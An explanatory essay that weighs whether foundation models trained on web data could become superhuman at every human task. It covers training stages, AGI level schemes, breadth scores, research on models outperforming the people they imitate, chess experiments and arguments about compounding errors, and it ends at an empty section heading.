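# Can foundation models trained on internet-scale data reach superhuman performance across all human tasks?

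## What the claim says and how the models are made

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on a very broad collection of data, mostly text from the internet, and then adapt to many tasks. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Some developers expect that the same method, with more computing power and better training, will produce machines that outdo humans at more or less everything.

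Such talk increased in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra and announced an "AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

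The claim is that foundation models can become superhuman, meaning better than the best human specialist, at every task humans perform. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set. How plausible the claim sounds depends heavily on how one interprets it, and the interpretations are easier to distinguish after learning how developers make these models.

### From web text to agent

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), written by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is unfinished in itself but serves as the common base for many applications. The researchers thought "language model" was too narrow, since the same approach works on images, speech and protein sequences, and that "general-purpose model" hid the need for further adaptation.

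One question can serve to follow the stages of that adaptation. *My train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. Can I make a 16:30 meeting ten minutes' walk from the station?* (The train gets in at 16:15 and the traveller reaches the meeting at 16:25, with five minutes to spare.)

The largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. The network gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over the whole collection. Nobody has to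 label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token. Bommasani and colleagues call this self-supervision and say that the supply of unlabelled data, faster hardware and a network design called the Transformer helped make the scale possible.

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it gets. Given the train question, it might produce a correct answer, since the web has many worked sums. It might just as well produce a second question about a bus, since questions like this often appear in lists on school worksheets.

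The models get their breadth from pretraining. Adding up travel times helps to predict the token after "so you will arrive at", and knowing some law helps to predict the next line of a contract. A single training objective therefore rewards progress in both arithmetic and law, though no one sets either as a separate goal. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters, compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion, and could take on a new task from a plain description in its prompt. Bommasani and colleagues write that OpenAI had neither trained it specifically for that nor expected it.

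In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to mastering everything else. Musser notes that human brains do not work that way, since people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. That objection is weak, because a machine need not be organized like a brain. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects more convincingly that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. If a model needs that much text to become good at something, we would expect it to be worst at the tasks people have written least about.

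The next step is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good replies. After this, the model answers a question about a train, where before it might have added a similar question about a bus.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers to the same question, such as a bare "yes", a "yes" with a warning that five minutes is a thin margin, and a lecture on rail travel. People mark which they prefer, probably the one with the warning. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Human preferences set the target in this stage, and the mathematics of this stage matters to the dispute over whether imitation limits how well a model can perform.

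Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not rely on human taste. The model makes many attempts at a problem, often with pages of working, and a program compares each result with the known answer, here 16:25. Training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. The working need not resemble anything a person ever wrote. The method needs an automatic check, which is often available in mathematics and programming, but there is no answer key for whether five minutes is *enough* for this traveller and this meeting.

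Last, a developer can turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser, a calendar or a command line and letting it work in many steps. Given the train question, an agent could look up the live timetable, find that the train is running twelve minutes late, and write to the other participants to move the meeting, though it could also make a mistake, such as moving the wrong meeting.

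### Better than whom?

"Better than humans" can mean better than the average person, better than a typical professional or better than the best specialist alive. The most widely used scale is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced in *Position* (2023). They rate a system's performance against adults who have the relevant skill. For instance, they would judge English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English.

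| Level | Performance required | Example with a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
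| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes |

The scheme treats generality separately, classing each system as either narrow or general. A general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging overall, though already Competent at short essays and simple code. The scale has dated less than those ratings, which are now three years old. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split between narrow and general. They propose five grades of generality instead.

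Even the highest level on this scale, artificial superintelligence, requires less than the claim does. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but "probably not" 100%, because individual humans are uneven too. A system could therefore count as artificial superintelligence and still lose to people at some tasks. OpenAI's charter requires only that AGI outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". One of the definitions listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is closer to the claim, since it requires all human cognitive skills at a level above the smartest humans.

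The best-specialist yardstick is also the hardest to apply. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Levels scheme, proposes testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same tasks, under the same conditions, across ten mental faculties. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. The paper acknowledges that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability, and that the top score in a sample is statistically unreliable. A sample of two thousand adults will probably contain no leading heart surgeon. Nobody can identify the world's best therapist the way they can identify the world chess champion, so "better than the best" has no settled meaning for a good deal of human work.

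### At which tasks?

The smallest reasonable range is written tasks, where both the question and the answer are text. A much larger range is all desk work, which includes meetings, phone calls, half-finished spreadsheets and projects that run for months. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, argues that forecasters talk about machines doing everything a person can do without ever having listed what that is. Its sample jobs range from advice nurse to chief executive. Its sample tasks include planning a child's summer, which involves tracking hundreds of constraints and coordinating the schedules of friends, family and other caregivers. The essay also argues that benchmarks mostly cover what is easy to measure, and that developers find it easiest to train on the same things.

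Read plainly, the phrase "all human tasks" also includes physical work, such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen, wiring a house, and nursing, so the claim requires robots as well as models. Most definitions of AGI leave physical work out. Morris and colleagues say that physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not a precondition for it.

People want a human to do some tasks, however skilled a machine might be. Someone may prefer a human therapist, for example, or want to know that a song was sung by a person. If such tasks count, the claim is false by definition. It makes more sense to exclude them when assessing what models are able to do, but to consider them when the question is about jobs.

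### By which method?

On a strict reading, the claim covers models pretrained on internet-scale data and then lightly tuned, roughly as the first ChatGPT was. A looser reading also includes models that are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and use tools. Most of the recent evidence comes from these models, so it is a poor guide to what pretraining alone could do.

The loosest reading of the claim includes successors that AI systems design themselves. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research without human input. If such a system invented a quite different kind of machine that reached superhuman performance across all human tasks, foundation models would have led to that result without achieving it themselves.

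It is also unclear whether a model's tools should count toward its abilities. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate, though they admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a search engine makes up for unreliable recall, or a very long prompt makes up for the lack of lasting memory, and they warn that such workarounds can be mistaken for real breadth. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants the work done, unless the workaround fails.

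It also matters whether one system has to do every task. The AGI Society points to OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The combined best results of several systems are more impressive than what any one of them could produce.

### Why "all" is so much stronger than "most"

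Suppose a system attempts five tasks, and the best human specialist at each scores 100. The system scores 180, 160, 150, 130 and 40. Its average is 132, which is superhuman, and it beats the specialist on four tasks, so it is superhuman at most of them. But it scores below the specialist on the fifth, so it is not superhuman at every task, and improving on the other four would not change that.

A system's chance of beating the best specialist at every task falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. If it had a 99% chance at each of 1,000 tasks, and those chances were independent, its chance of succeeding at all of them would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. For even odds, it would need about a 99.93% chance at each task. Real tasks are not independent. A skill that helps with one task often helps with similar ones, which improves the odds, but a weakness can also affect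 many tasks. A system that interprets images poorly, for example, would fall short at a whole group of tasks that depend on vision.

A similar pattern appears in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Under a stricter rule, closer to the "all" in the claim, a success required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, and the same five models' average fell to 85.8%.

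### An attempt to score breadth

Hendrycks and colleagues have tried to measure the breadth of an AI's abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. Each ability is divided into narrower skills with sample tasks, many of them adapted from tests for people, and anyone can grade a system by hand.

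| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
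| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

As of August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues project website listed no newer model, so the 57% score describes a system that is well over a year old and should not be taken as a measure of current ones. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. People in the field call this unevenness the "jagged frontier".

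Like any average, the total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and suffer from a kind of amnesia. To address this, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes tracking how the score changes depending on how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. At the strict end, multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them gives GPT-5 a result of zero, because one of its scores is zero.

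The framework also sets a low bar for the claim at issue. A perfect score would mean having the abilities of one very capable, well-educated adult, excluding physical skills. By design, the framework does not measure the combined expertise of all specialists, or anything beyond it, so a system could score 100% and still be far from superhuman breadth. A low score on a basic ability, however, is strong evidence that a system lacks it.

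### What a single failure refutes

In *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such example would be enough to show that Astra, as tested, is not superhuman at all human tasks, because "all" permits no exceptions. It would not refute the claim that Astra beats people at most tasks, or at most paid work.

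A model's failure at a task is weak evidence about what the next model can do. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, but this was not a permanent limit of the method, since GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 about two years later. The score for long-term memory storage, however, stayed at zero while nearly everything else improved. A failure that persists through several generations of larger models starts to be evidence against the method itself, and the evidence is stronger if someone can explain why the training could not supply the missing skill. No finite list of passed tests can prove that models are superhuman at all tasks, although Morris and colleagues reasonably suggest that at some point any undiscovered failures would be too odd to matter in practice.

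Theory and small experiments can show whether learning from human data sets a limit in principle, and trend lines can show how fast measured performance has risen. Exams, coding records, error rates and new discoveries show what particular systems can do now, and trials on paid jobs come closest to the work people want done. None of these covers every human task, so a judgement about "all" tasks also has to rest on argument and on expert forecasts, which are evidence of informed opinion and only as good as their track record.

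## Theory and small experiments: how a model of human text can outperform its authors

Pretraining rewards a network for matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right. If most of the people who write about a question get it wrong, the model lowers its loss by predicting the wrong answer. Such a model therefore seems unable to do better than the people it learned from. The essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* starts from a conversation in which someone made this argument, which is probably most people's first thought.

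A model trained to predict human text can outperform the people who wrote it, for two reasons. Predicting what everyone will write takes more knowledge than any one writer has. The model also learns from a crowd, which can be right more often than any of its members.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that text can be harder to predict than to write. The web probably contains lists of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever made such a list only had to multiply, but a model that is given the large number first must factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict how the experiment would go. Even mistakes are harder to predict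 than to make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone so well that she reproduces their slips, though she need not be prone to them herself.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (2025) restates the argument using the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night. Johannes Kepler later used these records to show that planets move in ellipses. A model that had to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would lower its loss by working out the ellipses, even though Brahe never did.

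So the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but that doesn't show that a real network will get there. Readers who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out that we can infer little from a perfect score about how close a particular system can come to it, and that nearly every task has room above the human level, including chess and calculating digits of pi. The 2025 restatement acknowledges that what is possible in principle may differ from what present methods achieve. It also cites studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics, which is uncomfortably close to the Brahe example.

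Models passed people at next-token prediction years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token of a random web text, see the answer, and then guess the one after. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model more than a thousand times smaller beat every player. Practice hardly helped. Seven people who kept going for about five hours each scored between 26% and 32%. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. The odd way that models split text may have held people back, or leaving out the other tokens may have skewed the comparison, but the researchers could not tell which.

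Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the most likely one. So in a second experiment, 54 people rated how confident they were that one of two candidate tokens was the real one. The researchers used the answers to estimate human perplexity, which is loss on another scale, and found it was worse than that of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This estimate is rougher because people are bad at stating exact probabilities and could choose from only eleven.

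Yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted text better than people because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good predictor may still plan poorly.

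A perfect predictor might also write like an ordinary person, because ordinary people wrote most of what it predicts. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It compared models of different sizes with people who filled in missing words, and the larger models matched the people's choices more closely.

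Which kind of answer a model gives may depend on the prompt. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model that has picked up a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, the model would answer as an astronomer would, since that is what usually follows such a question. If given the prompt "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it would use the pattern. Reinforcement learning is one way to get such knowledge out of a model, but there is a much simpler one.

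### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set out when a model can beat the people it imitates. They call everyone who produces training data an "expert", however weak, and assume that all the experts answer the same questions equally often. Each answer earns a score. The model achieves transcendence if its average score is higher than the best single expert's average:

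R(model) > max R(expert *i*), taken over all the experts.

Under ideal conditions, including unlimited data and the ability to learn any pattern, the model learns exactly the average of the experts' habits. If three experts would give a certain answer 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the model gives it 50% of the time.

Drawing an answer from this model is therefore the same as asking an expert picked at random. The model's average score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score. If the experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model averages 60. More data or computing power would not help, because the proof already assumes the model has enough of both.

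### Temperature and the majority vote

The solution is to sample the answers differently. Temperature is a setting that people choose when they run a model, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. At temperature 1, the program picks each token with the probability the model gave it. At lower temperatures, it favours likelier tokens more strongly. It usually does this by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. At temperatures near zero, it almost always picks the likeliest token.

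Suppose many people have written about a question with five possible answers. Each writer gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of the four wrong answers 15% of the time. At temperature 1, the model is also right 40% of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the right answer and 0.0225 for each wrong one. After these are rescaled to sum to 1, the model is right 0.16 / (0.16 + 4 × 0.0225) = 64% of the time. At temperatures near zero, it is almost always right, even though each writer is right only 40% of the time.

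Now suppose that 45% of the answers share one misconception, as when many people name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The right answer still gets 40%, and the remaining 15% is split evenly among the other three.

| Temperature | Model is right, errors spread evenly | Model is right, 45% share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 24% |
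| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The slight gain at 0.5 in the last column comes from removing rare wrong answers. Below that temperature, the most common wrong answer dominates. Lowering the temperature to zero is equivalent to a vote in which the most common answer wins, so it helps only where that answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always taking the top answer would beat that expert.

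The vote can work with just one person who knows the answers but makes random mistakes, because the mistakes are spread across different wrong answers and the right answer remains the most common. It can also work when no one is good at everything. If ten specialists each know a different tenth of the answers and guess at random among five options on the other questions, each is right 28% of the time overall. On any question, the right answer makes up 28% of the text and each wrong answer 18%, so the vote is right every time.

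### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They trained models of 50 million parameters on written records of games from the website Lichess. The records contained only the moves and the result, not the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players with ratings up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths, and forfeited a game if it failed five times to produce a legal move.

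At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. The 1500 model did not outperform the players in its training data.

Most of the gain came from a few important positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same positions. Lowering the temperature for the 1000 model raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

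Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Players rated 1500 lack knowledge, and largely the same knowledge, so a vote among them can't supply it. In support, the researchers found that players chose from a narrower range of moves as the rating limit rose. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that appeared many times.

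More recent chess work supports the same conclusion. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a larger model on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800 and had it always play its top-scoring legal move (equivalent to temperature zero). It reached a rating of 1837 against a weakened Stockfish, and 1890 after further training on games by players rated above 2200. These ratings aren't on Lichess's scale, so they can't be compared directly with the players' ratings, but raising the players' minimum rating by 400 points raised the model's rating by only about 50. Badanin also cites a network of similar size that learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of human moves and reached 2895 on Lichess. That gap is huge even allowing for the different scales, which suggests that the human data limited the imitating models more than their networks did.

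Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models on reading-comprehension questions, and lower temperatures improved the answers. That supports the mechanism but doesn't demonstrate transcendence, because nobody compared the models with the individuals whose writing they had learned from. The researchers say that removing errors offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary on the chess work, describes the chess result as a better way of pooling human knowledge, which seems right for that experiment.

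### Copying the right people

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of random errors "skill denoising" and add two other ways a model can outperform its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". To test all three, they built a fictional world, so that no model could already know its facts. It has about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by about 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." They then simulated experts, each with their own version of the facts, in which some of the true names were replaced by others of the same type. They trained a language model on short paragraphs produced by all the experts and tested it on completing sentences about the true facts of the fictional world.

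In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, models stayed close to the level of their experts. The same arithmetic as before explains the gain. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 give many different wrong names.

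Real people's errors are not independent, so a vote often goes wrong. Skill selection can still work, provided that people write mostly about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model which samples plainly can beat both only if

average over questions *x* of [r(*a*, *x*) − r(*b*, *x*)] × [g(*a*, *x*) − g(*b*, *x*)] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected score on the question and g is the share of the text about that question which the expert wrote. In words, whoever is better at a question should tend to have written more about it.

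For example, suppose a lawyer answers 90% of law questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally about both fields, the model also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, with no change of temperature. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when everyone answers every question equally often. If each wrote 80% of the text in the *other's* field, the model would score 42%, worse than either of them. Experts writing more in the fields they know better is necessary for this gain but not sufficient, because when one expert is worse at everything, any text from that person lowers the model's score.

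In the selection experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of 10% or 1% of the whole. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more strictly the experts kept to their own areas. But even the least strict experts wrote about a fact only one time in five when it came from an area where they knew nothing.

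Cunningham thinks language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write about what they know, and gives conspiracy theories and partisan politics as likely exceptions. Astrology illustrates the problem, because the people who write most about the character of Virgos are astrologers. When asked about Virgos in October 2023, GPT-4 listed their traits as if they were facts.

### Combining what no one person knows

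Skill generalization applies to questions that no single expert can answer, whereas in denoising and selection somebody already knows the answer. Suppose two shoppers know that bread, cheese and wine cost 10 together. One also knows that the bread costs 3, and the other that the cheese costs 2. Neither can work out the price of the wine, but anyone who reads both their notes can work out that it costs 5. Cunningham derives the same result in a simple linear model of questions and answers. Skill generalization matters a great deal for the claim about superhuman breadth because it produces answers that nobody knew.

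Abreu and colleagues tested it with questions that join two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, where one expert knew the screenwriter and another knew the award. They showed the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model 80,000 examples that joined two facts known to the same expert. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed between experts, compared with the 20% it would have scored by guessing the most common suitable name. The model had learned the separate facts almost perfectly, so its errors usually came from failing to combine them.

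Rewording the single-fact paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%, but rewording the joined examples had no effect. Letting the model write out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, helped much more. When it named the screenwriter before the award, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task back into selection, since the model now looks up two facts one after the other, and some expert knew each of them. This distinction hardly matters to a person who only wants the answer, and today's models routinely work in steps.

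The researchers also have a theory of when combining should emerge. A network could memorize every joined fact separately, or store the single facts and learn one rule for joining them. If training favours the simpler solution, the network should learn the rule once the joined examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which reflects the complexity the rule itself adds. By a rough count the experiment met this condition, with 80,000 examples against 54,500 facts, unless the rule adds a lot of complexity. The score of 34% suggests that real training doesn't find the simpler solution as reliably as the theory assumes. Preliminary runs gave little reason to think that a bigger model would fix this, though the researchers didn't test any model close to the size of the leading ones.

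In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found similarly uneven generalization to unfamiliar situations. They trained a network on Stockfish's choices in ordinary positions, then tested it on strange ones. On boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90% of its moves were still legal, so it had learned the rules in a fairly general way. But only 14% of its moves were among Stockfish's ten best, compared with 94% in ordinary positions. On puzzles that were closer to normal chess, its performance dropped very little.

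### From the best person to the best at every task

Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. A model can beat the average person, the averaged answer of a group, the best single person overall, or whoever is best on each separate question. Transcendence is the third grade, while the claim that models can outdo the best specialist at every task is much closer to the fourth.

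The model that scored 78% beat both the lawyer and the cryptographer overall, and so achieved transcendence. But the lawyer still beat it at law, 90% to 78%, and the cryptographer beat it at cryptography by the same margin. A chatbot that knows more than any one person could likewise lose to a specialist in every field.

Denoising can also let a model outperform specialists in their own field, if the field has many specialists who are about equally good and make different mistakes. But denoising works like a vote, which goes against anyone who is far ahead of the rest. If only one surgeon in the world knows the right way to do an operation, a vote among surgeons will choose a worse way, and a vote among astronomers in 1610 would have rejected Kepler's ellipses. For tasks that people rarely write about, there may be too little text for denoising to work.

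Cunningham argues that the fourth grade needs something beyond averaging and specialization. A model might combine facts from different people, start from better assumptions about the world than people do, or use knowledge that people apply but can't put into words. In 2023 Cunningham had no clear-cut example of a language model outperforming people through better assumptions, or of a question that only a model could answer. He also notes that people's judgement defines the right answer for some tasks, such as saying what an ordinary sentence means, so a model can be more consistent than a typical person on those tasks but not more correct than people in general.

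The small experiments therefore show that, under specific, testable conditions, a model can outperform every person it learned from. They do not show whether it could do so at every task, because some tasks would require a skill that none of its sources had. Abreu and colleagues call acquiring such a skill "skill discovery" and leave it outside their framework.

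## Arguments that imitation has a ceiling, and what reinforcement learning changes

A model can outperform the people it imitates without gaining any skill that all of them lacked. Some researchers doubt that imitation can achieve even this. They expect a system that learns by predicting human data to fail on long tasks, or to learn the patterns in the data without the principles behind them.

### Compounding errors

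Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the best-known argument of this kind. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance *e* of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers. If nothing ever brings it back, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

An error rate of 1% per token leaves a 37% chance of a correct answer after 100 tokens, and almost none after 1,000.

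Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three premises behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of one another, and no error can be undone. LeCun acknowledges the independence assumption in his slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and calls it "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

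The third premise makes the biggest difference. If a model immediately repairs nine errors in ten but the tenth is fatal, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to 90%. That chance still falls towards zero as the task gets longer. If instead no error is fatal, and a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track at each later step, the chance of being on track settles at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or 91%, however long the task is. Miranda proposes this kind of error model as the alternative to LeCun's.

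| Steps | Every error is fatal | Nine errors in ten repaired at once, the rest fatal | No error fatal, 10% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 91% |

Whether real models recover from their mistakes is an empirical question. One side of the forum debate *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The other side asks why that should solve a familiar problem with imitation. A system trained on good examples has little to guide it once its own mistake puts it in a situation the examples never covered.

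Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a repetitive task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they couldn't write out their working, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

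The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Models did worse at turn 100 when the record contained more mistakes, and larger models were just as vulnerable. So the errors were not independent, and here that made the results worse than LeCun's formula implies. But models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering stayed just as accurate even when every earlier total was wrong.

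A more hopeful implication of the formula is that raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the task it can manage ten times longer. Its chance of success falls to half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step, which gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If every error were fatal, GPT-5's result would imply about one error per 10,000 steps.

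*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went much further, with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The researchers split the puzzle into its smallest steps, had several agents solve each step independently, and took a vote. They also flagged suspect answers to reduce the errors that agents share. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. A system with a 1% error rate per step would normally fail after about a hundred. The method depends on dividing the task into small steps, which is easy for this puzzle but much harder for a task like running a company.

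Records of more realistic work are hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how often agents complete software tasks of different lengths, defined by the time a human needs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent faces a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the ratio at between a quarter and a sixth. Ord has since abandoned the constant rate and concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk falls during a task, which would make agents more likely to finish long projects than a constant rate implies.

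*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the success rates. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, at 10% per hour for half of all tasks and 50% for the other half. The average risk is 30% in the first hour, but among the attempts that survive it falls to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because attempts at the hard tasks fail early. Running the same task repeatedly helps to distinguish this effect from a risk that falls within each task. Zhao analyzed repeated runs in METR's data. In an earlier release, the results for five leading models were evidence against a falling risk, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In a later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

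Zhao also cites a more informative figure from Nguyen and Fithian. When an agent attempts the same METR task several times, its attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the attempts were independent. Some of this agreement may come from technical conditions the runs share, but it suggests that agents often fail because they can't do a particular task, rather than because of a random slip. Checking and voting do little to prevent failures caused by a missing skill, though they help with random slips.

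LeCun also complained in 2024 that language models spend the same amount of computation on every token, so they can't spend more on a harder question. He expected systems that plan their answers to have a design "extremely different" from that of language models. The reasoning models that came afterwards still write one token at a time, but they can spend more computation on a question by writing more tokens.

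### A proof that learning from people is intractable

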